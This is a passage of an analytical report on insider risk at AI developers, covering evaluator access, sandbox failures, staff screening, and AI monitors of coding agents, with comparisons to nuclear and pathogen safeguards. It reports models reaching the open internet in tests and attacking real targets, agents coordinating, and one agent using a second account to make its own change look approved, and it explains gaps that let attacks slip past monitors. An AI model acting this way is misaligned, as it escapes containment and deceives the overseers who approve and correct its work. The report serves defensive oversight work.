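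Customers usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has shown them summaries by default, which makes it harder for rivals to train on the original text. An evaluator who needs the full reasoning is therefore asking for something valuable to rivals, and other kinds of deep access carry similar risks.

| Access | What an honest tester can learn | What a dishonest tester could gain |
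|---|---|---|
| Questions with safeguards on | Whether the public protections work | Little more than a customer gets |
| Questions with safeguards off | What the model can do | Dangerous answers or attack tools |
| Full written reasoning | Whether the model recognised the test | Material for training a rival model |
| Permission to fine-tune | What a thief could train it to do | A more dangerous model, while access lasts |
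| The weights | How the model works internally | A permanent copy, if they can remove it |

Graded access means giving each tester only the access their question requires. Someone testing the public classifiers can start as an ordinary customer, while someone measuring a model's biological capabilities needs its refusals turned off but doesn't need the weights. The developer can add access if early results justify it. It should agree in advance on how testers can request more, because otherwise it could delay the requests most likely to produce embarrassing results.

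A secure room suits work with weights or confidential documents. The tester works in a guarded office on a computer with no outside connection, and someone checks any notes or files before the tester takes them out. This makes it much harder to take a copy of the model, but the tester can still remember a dangerous answer. It also slows the work, because evaluators often rely on their own software, which the developer would want to inspect before allowing it in.

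In a supervised session, an employee of the developer watches the tester's work and can stop it. In a stricter version, the employee types the commands while the tester decides what to try. Supervision like this works for a short, risky experiment, but it would be exhausting for the employee if an agent runs overnight. An automatic monitor that can stop the run makes more sense in that case.

Supervising outside testers can conflict with their independence. Testers need to keep some questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. But the developer needs a log of each session in case a tester misuses the model. One solution is to encrypt the log and split the key between the two organisations, so that neither can read it alone. They could agree to open it after an alarm, or at the end of the evaluation, once the questions no longer need protection.

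The evaluator and the developer should also both approve each tester's access. A manager at the evaluator can confirm that the person works there and that the test is part of an agreed plan. Someone at the developer can check the model, safeguards and expiry date. Each approver has information the other lacks, and a dishonest tester can't get both approvals from friends at the same organisation.

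The depth of access has varied widely even for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One of its staff spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring. rud.is reports that this person found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as the weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. This is only partly reassuring, because three weeks of expert work didn't uncover the worst problems.

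METR had much less access for a later review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The reviewers could assess Anthropic's arguments but couldn't test its systems. They started the review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

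### Test environments built by someone else

When an outside evaluator builds the test environment, the developer depends on that evaluator to contain the model. In the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the evaluator had misconfigured the network and Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards, but neither noticed that the combination was dangerous.

According to thezvi, Anthropic looked for the problem only after the trouble at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. That review covered 141,006 test runs. thezvi writes that all of them had unintended internet access, but a follow-up letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office gives the figure only as the number of runs reviewed.

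According to the letter, Anthropic had not fully answered questions about which models and period the review covered, whether anyone had warned the company of the risk, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A later search identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that this search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as there were runs in the earlier review, and that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

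The shared partner suggests a common cause, such as a reused template. A second reviewer from the same company might have made the same assumption. A reviewer from Anthropic would have been more independent. An automated test of the network connection would have been better still, because it wouldn't rely on anyone's understanding of how the environment was supposed to work.

Anthropic could also have noticed the problem, since the models' traffic passed through its servers. But rud.is reports that Anthropic's offline monitor sampled only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. At that rate, if an agent made 300 requests, the monitor would have about a 45% chance of sampling at least one. It would then have had to identify a target in a hacking test as real.

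A separate incident at the AI Security Institute, in which models acted against real targets, had a different cause. The institute had intentionally given the models internet access, so a check for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong. The institute needed to limit what the models could do online and monitor them live. In mid-August, more than a week after the institute reported the incident, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. Developers and evaluators should therefore agree in advance on who keeps the logs and how quickly the other side can see them after an incident, even if the test questions otherwise stay secret.

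By the end of August, Anthropic had written rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weakened cyber safeguards, and had asked all of these organisations to agree to them. The rules include the sandbox checks and separate storage of access keys described in the previous section. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review of the July break-ins and the incident at the institute.

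The new rules address the mistake behind the July break-ins, but they rely on a promise to check the sandbox, which is weaker than proof that someone checked it. Anthropic could require a fresh sandbox test before each evaluation and have its own software block any model with reduced safeguards from starting until the sandbox passes. If an evaluator changed the network during the evaluation, the software could suspend the model's key until the environment passed again. A partner's mistake would then delay testing by a few hours, and the model would have no chance to act on it.

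## Screening and monitoring the people and AI agents that hold access

The controls described so far apply equally to an honest engineer and a thief. Screening and monitoring are meant to tell the two apart, before the company grants access or soon after someone misuses it. A company needs them because a second approver has no reason to refuse a request from an employee who will do the approved work but secretly keep a copy.

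### What each check can reveal

| Check | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-employment check | False identity, invented jobs, some criminal records | A motive that develops after hiring |
| Continuing evaluation | New outside work, debts, threats, changed conduct | Anything the person hides well |
| Review at a role change or departure | Leftover permissions, unusual copying in past months | Copying older than the period reviewed |
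| Behavioural alert | Odd transfers, logins or searches, within minutes or days | Misuse that looks like normal work |
| Decoy file | Snooping, at the moment someone opens the file | Theft of files the person may use |

A pre-employment check relies on other people to confirm a candidate's claims, so the employer has to reach the right people. The Wire China describes an example from the trial of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whose case is discussed below. Prosecutors said that when Ding applied to a Chinese start-up programme, he named a Google vice-president as a referee but gave an email address he had set up himself. They said he downloaded a voice changer the day before the programme was due to call. It is unclear whether the call took place, but the programme admitted him. A careful employer would contact the referee through the referee's company instead of using the details on the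 form.

Even a thorough check reveals little about what someone will do years later. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo mainly from the research organisation Apollo Research, cites Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who hid his spying for decades, and describes how the American government now vets cleared staff continuously. An AI developer could do a modest version of this by asking staff in its highest access tiers to declare outside work and financial interests each year, and to discuss in confidence any pressure they are under. Military and laboratory programmes, covered in the next section, go much further.

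A move to a more sensitive team should trigger a fuller check before the new access starts. Someone who resigns should lose access to weights and reduced-safeguard models the same day, since few people need either to hand over their work. The company should also review what that person copied earlier, because a thief who plans to leave will often take the files before resigning.

Decoy files include fake documents, fake passwords and the fake weights that Anthropic planned. An AI agent told to search a whole file system may open a decoy without anyone intending it and cause a false alarm.

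### Why most alerts point to innocent people

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious. Its monitoring system flags 90% of malicious staff and 1% of honest staff. It will flag 4 or 5 of the malicious insiders and about 50 of the 4,995 honest employees. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is

(0.9 × 5) / (0.9 × 5 + 0.01 × 4,995) = 4.5 / 54.45 ≈ 8%

The alert has raised the chance that the person is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12. That justifies a closer look, but the person is still probably innocent. If the company has only one malicious insider, the chance after the alert is about 1 in 57.

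Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would catch only half a real case more on average, and the system would still flag all 50 innocent people. For a flagged person to be as likely guilty as innocent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. The number of innocent people flagged also depends on how often the system reassesses each employee. If the false-alarm rate is 1% a month and the alarms are independent, the system will flag about 570 innocent employees at least once in a year.

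Least privilege reduces the number of people who could steal something, and it can also make alerts more reliable because the company has fewer people to monitor. If only 200 people can reach the weights and two of the five insiders are among them, the same system flags about two honest people and two malicious ones. A decoy can also produce more reliable alerts than a more sensitive system. A decoy that catches only 30% of insiders but is triggered by just 1 in 5,000 honest employees would flag one innocent person for every one or two insiders.

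The company's response to an alert should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. If each alert pauses a transfer for half a day, the company loses about 27 days of work over 55 alerts, which is worth it to interrupt four or five thefts. But if it dismissed an employee after every alert, it would fire 50 innocent people. So software can reasonably stop an action after one alert, but nobody should accuse the employee without a second kind of evidence.

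The second check has to separate the guilty from the innocent better than the first did. Suppose a search of a year of file transfers clears 95% of the innocent people while still implicating 90% of the guilty. That leaves about four guilty people and two or three innocent ones, few enough to investigate properly. An interview alone would do much worse, because a competent liar gives much the same answers as an honest employee.

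### The Google case

Because Google relied on an interview, Linwei Ding nearly left unnoticed. According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), his job on Google's AI supercomputers gave him legitimate access to confidential files. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied material into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 500 of them to a personal account. Google had software that monitored certain data transfers, but this method helped him evade immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer resembled the original files. Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have been a simpler defence.

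Google's monitoring did catch a later batch of 66 files, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account in December 2023. The Wire China reports that some contained information about Google staff, so the company suspected he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case.

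Ding took that call in China, where he was running his own start-up. At his request, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in America the same day to make it look as though he was at work. Google had a system that could compare where someone's badge was used with where they logged in. Prosecutors did not mention an alert from it in the indictment, so it is unclear whether Ding hid his location or the system failed.

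Google found the older uploads only after a tip. On 29 December, someone told its security staff that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing a month earlier. Investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads, 19 months after the first one. The same search on 8 December would have found them three weeks sooner. Google's monitoring had detected only the last and smallest part of the theft, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it.

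The early interview also warned Ding. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he downloaded them after assuring Google that he had deleted everything.

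A routine review when Ding resigned might also have failed. His main uploads had stopped almost eight months earlier, so a search of the last 90 days would have found only the batch Google already knew about. For people with sensitive access, a company needs to keep transfer logs for at least a couple of years and search them by person, since an employee may use more than one outside account, as Ding did.

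A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyers had argued that the files were personal notes, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. In August, the judge acquitted him of the espionage charges, but the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a prison sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

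The stolen secrets concerned chips and data-centre software, and nobody accused Ding of trying to make a weapon. The delay would matter even more in a weapons case, because Anthropic expects a biological project to take months, and an investigation that starts after 19 months could easily come too late.

### The OpenAI recorder case

ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports on the second known case. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a listening device wrapped in toilet paper in a conference room where executives discuss confidential research and plans. OpenAI used its own AI models to trace the device and identified Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined its product team in July 2025. An FBI affidavit alleges that a hidden camera recorded him checking the device. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

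These are allegations, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on The Wall Street Journal. A judge first held him as a flight risk but in November ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he must pay half of it and that three friends guaranteed the rest.

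Alfozan's motive is in dispute. The FBI's director alleged that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, was trying to capture discussions of OpenAI's most advanced technology. In a motion for release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The charge is unrelated to weapons.

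If the allegation is true, hiring checks and restrictions on who could enter the room both failed, but staff found the device within days. Public accounts don't show whether they found it in a routine search or by luck. A company can't rely on luck, so it should search such rooms regularly and record who enters them.

*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter control of employees' access to sensitive information. That is reasonable, but a two-person rule on computer access would not have stopped someone from planting a microphone. By listening to a meeting, an insider could also learn a lot about the other controls, such as which alarms don't work or when the company will move weights to a new data centre.

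OpenAI handled its investigation better than Google handled its investigation of Ding. The arrest came nine days after the discovery, and the company gathered evidence about the device before confronting anyone. Most behavioural alerts flag people who have probably done nothing, but this base-rate problem was much easier here because investigators had physical evidence of an act that almost certainly had a culprit.

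### Privacy and nationality

Employees have good reasons to object to this kind of monitoring. Financial checks and questions about family can expose private matters unrelated to work, and 50 innocent people may have to explain them every time the system runs. A company can limit the intrusion by recording work on sensitive systems in detail and not monitoring personal devices or private life. It can also apply a two-person rule to the monitoring itself, so that a curious or vindictive investigator can't open a named colleague's records alone.

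Protecting privacy can leave gaps in monitoring. In February 2026, a fairly small minority of Anthropic staff had opted out of automated monitoring of their AI coding agents. Some worked with customers' data, which the monitoring could not yet protect properly. The exemption is understandable, but it means that some people who handle sensitive data are monitored less. It would be better to run a separate monitor inside the restricted environment and let only its alerts out.

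Selecting people by nationality is unfair and a poor test. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff come from one foreign country and two of the five malicious insiders are among them. The rate of malicious insiders in that group would be more than two and a half times the rate among everyone else, but 998 of the 1,000 would be innocent, and a company that watched only them would miss the other three insiders. The rule would also have missed Hanssen, an American who spied for Moscow. The company needs to know if a government is threatening an employee's relatives, but foreign staff who expect suspicion may be less willing to report it.

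The two known cases both involve foreign nationals, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. Prosecutors denied at trial that nationality was the reason. The Wire China notes that the Justice Department's China Initiative led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin before the government ended it in 2022. Screening is fairer when developers ask everyone in the same access tier the same questions about outside work, debts and pressure, and act on the answers and on what people do with their access.

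### Dissent and whistleblowing

A monitoring system that can show who copied model weights could also help a company look for internal critics, or for the anonymous sources who told Axios about its unreleased models. If staff expect that, some will keep their concerns to themselves, and outsiders will learn less about models they can't test.

False alarms make retaliation easier. If each honest employee had a 1% chance of a false alarm each month, almost half would have at least one alert on file after five years. A manager who wanted to remove a critic could probably use an old alert as a pretext. The company should delete alerts it has cleared, or at least keep them away from managers and out of performance reviews.

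OpenAI's dismissals in autumn 2026 show how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* on 2 October that the company had fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. There is a serious case for enforcing confidentiality rules on safety staff. They may work with models whose safeguards are off and know where the company's defences are weak, so a careless disclosure could help an attacker. If a company excused well-intentioned breaches, it would also have to judge the intentions of everyone who broke the rules.

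However, safety researchers are the most likely to learn that a model is dangerous or that a test was inadequate. Abdullahi's report links the dismissals to questions about AI oversight and independent testing. If the researchers were trying to get a risk examined, firing them could discourage others from raising concerns, even if they broke a valid rule. Whether OpenAI acted fairly depends on what the researchers disclosed, to whom, and whether they had a safe way to raise the same concern. An allegation of mishandling information is also very different from one of stealing or misusing a model.

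A protected reporting channel would make these cases easier to settle. Staff need a way to reach someone outside their management, such as an independent board member, an outside lawyer or a regulator, without the insider-threat team learning who they are. If the evidence is dangerous, the recipient can read it in a secure room at the company, so the employee doesn't need to take a copy home. The company should tell staff in advance which disclosures it will protect, since a promise that covers only "appropriate" reports leaves them unsure which reports qualify.

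The reporting channel also needs protection from abuse by managers and employees. A manager could use a confidentiality charge to punish someone who has filed a report, so a person outside that manager's team should approve any dismissal. A thief could file a report as cover, so filing one should not entitle anyone to keep access to weights. The company can suspend the person's access, continue their pay and have someone independent examine both the report and the suspected theft. Suspension would frustrate an honest employee, but it would harm them much less than losing their job over an alert.

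### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now hold many of the permissions that worry security teams. Pistillo and colleagues argue that an agent meets the usual definition of an insider risk because it has authorised access and can do harm with it, intentionally or by mistake. They note that existing government programmes mostly define an insider as "a person" or "personnel", so these programmes may not cover agents. They recommend testing agents in conditions close to their real work, monitoring them continuously and revoking access when they misbehave.

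The memo goes a little too far in calling the risk from an agent "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. A company can run the same agent through thousands of tests and record every action without invading anyone's private life. It can also stop the agent instantly. But an agent works faster than a person and can run as thousands of copies. If one agent has a dangerous tendency, others running the same model probably have it too, whereas finding one thief among 5,000 employees is little evidence about the others.

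A serious alert about one agent should raise suspicion of every copy doing similar work, and the company may need to pause them all. Agents may also coordinate, as METR found OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A two-person rule would offer little protection if two such agents could satisfy it, since both could be pursuing the same result.

An agent needs its own account so the company can keep track of it. If it borrows an engineer's account, it can reach everything the engineer can, and the log doesn't show which of them acted. A dishonest engineer could then blame the agent. The agent's account should carry the name of the person responsible for it, have the same limits and expiry as access granted to a person, and have no right to approve requests. In the AI Security Institute incident described earlier, an agent used a second account to make its own change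 look approved.

### AI models as second reviewers

An AI reviewer can read far more commands than the 625 human approvers in the earlier example could, and it doesn't get bored. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on such a reviewer. In February 2026, an AI supervisor based on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90% of employees. It was meant to catch agents acting against their users' intentions. Anthropic has other security monitoring aimed at malicious staff, but the report containing these figures gave no detection rates for it.

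| Test of the supervisor | Attacks | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks written for the test | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by the AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real agent sessions edited to include an attack | 5 | All 5 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. A supervisor that caught 92% of the simple attacks in the long run would have about a 5% chance of catching all 37. The results on the five edited sessions are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. Anthropic called this an early pilot. Older Claude models generated some of the test material, and a newer model might hide an attack more skilfully.

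Partial coverage matters as much as the detection rate. The supervisor reads a session's earlier actions along with the one it is checking, so a single check can uncover something that happened an hour before. If software selects each action for checking with a 10% chance, and an agent takes 20 more actions after a harmful one, there is an 89% chance that the supervisor will see the harmful act. If the harmful act is the last one in the session, the chance is only 10%, and at a 91% detection rate the supervisor would catch about 9% of such acts. Checking the last action of every session would improve this with few extra checks.

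The supervisor flagged about 10,000 items a week. A second Claude model removed common false alarms, and a third step summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. Neither the supervisor nor Anthropic's staff found any action that would have contributed significantly to the serious harms the company was looking for. With so many flags and no known serious case, the base-rate problem applies to agents too.

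Anthropic tested the supervisor but not the filter that discards some of its flags. Both the filter and the researcher who reviews the remaining flags can miss a real attack. If the supervisor catches 91% of attacks, the filter keeps 80% of those, and the researcher recognises half of what remains, the process catches about 36%. The filter and researcher figures are invented, but Anthropic could measure the real ones by planting attacks. It had widened its monitoring of agents by August, but wider coverage would not stop a weak filter from discarding real attacks.

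The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as "similarly-trained" to Opus 4.5 and finds this somewhat reassuring because Opus 4.5 had behaved well in use. The similarity is less reassuring when one model reviews the other. If both learned from much the same data, a misleading code comment could cause both to misclassify unsafe code as safe. Under the shared-cause formula from the section on two-person rules, a second monitor would reduce the share of attacks missed from 9% to under 1% if its errors were independent, but only to about 5% if half of the misses had a shared cause.

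A reviewer from another developer would probably make more independent mistakes, but sending it confidential code would create a new leak. An open-weight model running on the company's own machines avoids the leak, though it may be weaker. Ordinary software also helps because it doesn't have to judge anyone's explanation, so a persuasive comment has no effect on it. For example, Anthropic uses automatic tests to check whether two machines that should never communicate can do so.

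A developer can let an AI reviewer block or escalate a request without letting it grant access. In February, Anthropic still had people review code before it entered shared codebases, and an AI model also checked whether each change did what its author claimed. For access to weights, an AI could similarly search the requester's recent activity and show anything odd to the person who decides whether to approve the request. That person may notice something the AI missed, provided they read the request before the AI's opinion.

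## Comparison with nuclear weapons, nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

Governments have decades of experience with people whose routine work requires access to things that could cause a catastrophe. The American rules for nuclear weapons, nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens are largely public. They set out, in much more detail than anything an AI developer has published, who may do the work and what a colleague must be able to notice. The rules also have a long record of failures.

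### The two-person concept for nuclear weapons

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction since amended, requires at least two qualified people wherever someone could tamper with a nuclear weapon, its delivery system or certain critical components. Units mark these areas as no-lone zones. Both people must hold a reliability certificate, have completed training, be assigned the task and know its safety and security requirements. They must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" and must stop any such act at once.

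The second person must understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong act, so a guard who knows nothing about missile wiring can't fill that role for an electrician. Crews can meet this standard partly because the Air Force requires them to follow the steps most important to nuclear safety and security exactly as written. A second person with the checklist can spot any departure from it. An engineer looking for a fault in a training run has no checklist, and a colleague might not be able to tell a malicious command from a clever one. AI developers could still write checklists for a few rare tasks, such as moving weights to a new data centre or replacing a storage disk.

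The Air Force treats the opportunity to tamper as a violation in itself. Staff must report anyone who was alone in a no-lone zone with a chance to interfere, even if nothing looks disturbed. In Europe, a two-person team must then inspect the components and confirm that the system is intact. By this standard, Anthropic's classifier gap was a violation from its first day, whether or not anyone misused it. But an AI developer can't resolve such a violation by inspection, because nobody can inspect what a contractor remembers.

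The rule lets partners briefly lose sight of each other if neither has a chance to do harm in that time. In a team of three or more, one person may use a lavatory alone if it gives no access to a weapon, because two qualified people remain to watch each other. Breaking the rule can be justified in a real emergency but not in an exercise.

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons bars some people from serving as partners. Two people with interim certificates, whose background investigations are unfinished, can't form a team. The guards at the entrance don't count as partners for someone inside. The Air Force also excludes anyone with Sigma 14 access from any team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information on how someone might set off a weapon without authority, so this keeps people who know how to defeat the controls away from the weapons. At an AI developer, the closest equivalents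 are the security staff and testers who know which alarms don't work. A large company could easily keep them off the list of people who can approve access to model weights, but a developer with two security staff would find this harder.

A two-person rule fails if both people agree to break it. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes missile launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time, but two rogue officers could still turn them together. Coded locks guard against such collusion. U.S. Air Force doctrine gives the example of permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code. If only higher command holds the code, a whole crew acting together can't use the weapon. An AI developer could similarly give an outside custodian part of the key to its encrypted backups, though this wouldn't protect the working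 copies used to serve customers.

A code also protects nothing if everyone knows it. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that commanders had for years kept the unlock code on Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that it could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### Reliability checks and the missile-crew cheating scandal

Both partners need certification under the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) grades posts by access and technical knowledge. People with both, such as missile crews and weapons mechanics, hold "critical" posts. Crane operators and others with access but no technical knowledge hold "controlled" posts. Clerks and cooks without access are outside the programme.

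This grading accounts for skill, unlike Anthropic's division between basic and sophisticated insiders. The military also applies its strictest checks to its most dangerous insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes such insiders from the threats it is meant to protect against.

An official reviews each candidate's records, medical screening and background investigation, interviews them in person, and then decides whether to certify them. Certified staff undergo drug tests, are investigated again every five years, and must report anything about themselves or colleagues that might affect reliability. The official also reconsiders each year whether every post is necessary. Commanders are responsible for the programme, and inspectors review it during wider inspections of nuclear units.

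The procedure for removing people from nuclear duties could help AI developers deal with false alarms. An official can suspend someone for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting to revoke their certificate. To revoke it, the official must give written reasons, and a more senior official must review the case.

The programme also keeps some medical information confidential. If a victim of sexual assault has chosen confidential reporting, a doctor can recommend a suspension without revealing the assault. An AI developer could similarly let a doctor recommend temporarily suspending an employee's sensitive access without telling the employee's manager the diagnosis.

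In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to their monthly proficiency tests, partly by text message. It soon implicated 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers for cheating or for knowing about it and saying nothing. All of them worked under the reliability programme. Investigators found the messages during a drug inquiry, not because a colleague had reported the cheating.

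The pass mark on the tests was 90%, but commanders considered scores when deciding promotions, so officers felt they needed 100%. About 95% of missile crews passed when the Air Force retested them, so most of the officers who cheated probably knew the material and wanted a perfect score. But the Air Force relied on the tests as evidence that an officer could recognise when a partner did something wrong, and the cheating at Malmstrom made the scores there unreliable as evidence of that.

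If the base had paired its officers at random, both partners would have been implicated in about 23% of crews, and at least one in about 74%. None of the 92 reported the others. If each had independently had even a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of no reports would have been under 1%. Shared pressure and loyalty had apparently made reporting very unlikely for all of them.

Cheating on a test is much less serious than misusing a missile, and working coded locks would still have prevented an unauthorised launch. But a whole team at an AI developer could similarly start breaking the rules together if it came to see access approvals as an obstacle to its deadline. Screening each member more thoroughly would do little to prevent this. An approver with a different manager and a different deadline would help more. The company could also remove the incentive to break the rules, as the Air Force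 did when it changed the monthly tests to pass or fail.

Several checks can also fail at once without anyone intending to break a rule. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours because several groups had skipped required inspections. An AI developer and its outside evaluator can similarly leave a sandbox unchecked if each assumes the other has checked it.

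### Civil nuclear plants and weapons material

Sabotage at a nuclear plant could release radioactive material, although a reactor can't explode like a bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's screening rule for commercial plants is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. It covers anyone who enters a plant's protected areas without an escort, guards, the officials who run the screening, and anyone who could harm safety or security by electronic means, "either on site or remotely". An AI developer should cover the same groups, because an insider can do most kinds of harm from a laptop, and the people who run the approval system can bypass it.

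Nuclear plants check applicants' identity, employment, credit, criminal record and references, and give them a psychological test. People in the most critical jobs also have a clinical interview. If a former employer doesn't answer within three working days, the plant has to find another source. Applicants can review what the plant has collected and correct mistakes.

Plants must also tell each other, on request, if they have refused or withdrawn someone's access for cause. This makes it harder for someone who loses access at one plant to gain it at another. Frontier AI developers have no known equivalent, although engineers often move between them. A shared record would help, but a false accusation could follow someone from company to company. AI staff would therefore need the same right to correct mistakes.

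After the initial checks, the plant relies on behavioural observation, which makes every worker partly responsible for watching the others. Workers must pass an exam on what to look for before they get access, and take refresher training about once a year. If a worker reports a concern about a colleague, an official must reassess the colleague's access and withdraw it if there is reason to doubt their reliability. Coworkers can notice a change over several months that someone approving a single request would miss. Observation would work much less well for an AI developer's remote contractors, who may never meet the people they work with.

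The Energy Department's *Human Reliability Program*, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter. It covers people who have access to nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material, or who know of weaknesses in how the department protects them in transit. Each year, participants need a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation that includes random drug and alcohol tests, and a security review. Officials must resolve any doubt against the employee. This makes sense when one mistake could be catastrophic, but it means some reliable people will lose their posts.

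Before adding a post to the programme, managers must consider whether other controls would make the post less dangerous, and use them if practicable. Before subjecting someone to intrusive checks, AI developers could likewise try to redesign the job so that it doesn't need access to weights.

A rule reproduced by FindLaw requires certain holders of nuclear material to identify every job that would let someone steal it, whether alone, with help from a person who lacks clearance, or by ordering or coercing someone else. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to list its chief executive, who could order an engineer to copy the model weights.

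Screening didn't prevent sabotage at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium. In August 2014, someone drained the oil from a turbine in the non-nuclear part of the plant, which badly damaged the turbine and shut the reactor for about four months. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified the culprit. Everyone with access had passed screening, so the screening results couldn't show who had opened the valve. To identify that person, the plant would have needed a second person at the valve or a record of who was there.

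The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would relax some staff checks. It would end repeat credit checks for people who already have access, and drop the annual review for workers whose supervisors see them often enough to judge their reliability. Plants could drop psychological assessments if they showed that no attack could cause a serious accident, even if nobody intervened. The commission estimates that the whole package, which covers much more than staff screening, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year.

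The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposed change would let owners "dramatically weaken" protection against terrorists. The change had apparently not taken effect by late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) describes a separate licensing rule as the first major reactor change finalised under the same presidential order.

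The case for ending repeat credit checks at nuclear plants is fairly good. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says updated criminal records and colleagues' observations reveal problems better than those checks do. AI developers should therefore hesitate before copying every check that nuclear plants use.

Less frequent audits are harder to justify, because an audit may be the only way to discover that nobody is doing the checks. The commission would extend the interval between audits from 12 to 24 months for contractors' programmes and from 24 to 36 months for the plants' own. Contractors would still face more frequent audits because plants can't observe their work as easily. For the same reason, an AI developer should audit its data vendors more often than its own hiring.

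### Pathogens and the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial.

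The FBI relied partly on genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask that Ivins kept. In 2011, a National Academies committee found that the similarities were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee didn't assess the rest of the case, such as the FBI's evidence that Ivins spent unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night before the attacks. The FBI's conclusion that Ivins was guilty therefore remains unproven.

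If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker was an expert with a legitimate reason to handle anthrax. Ivins also helped investigators analyse the letters before he became a suspect. An AI developer investigating misuse of its models could make the same mistake, because the employee best able to interpret the logs might be the one who misused the models.

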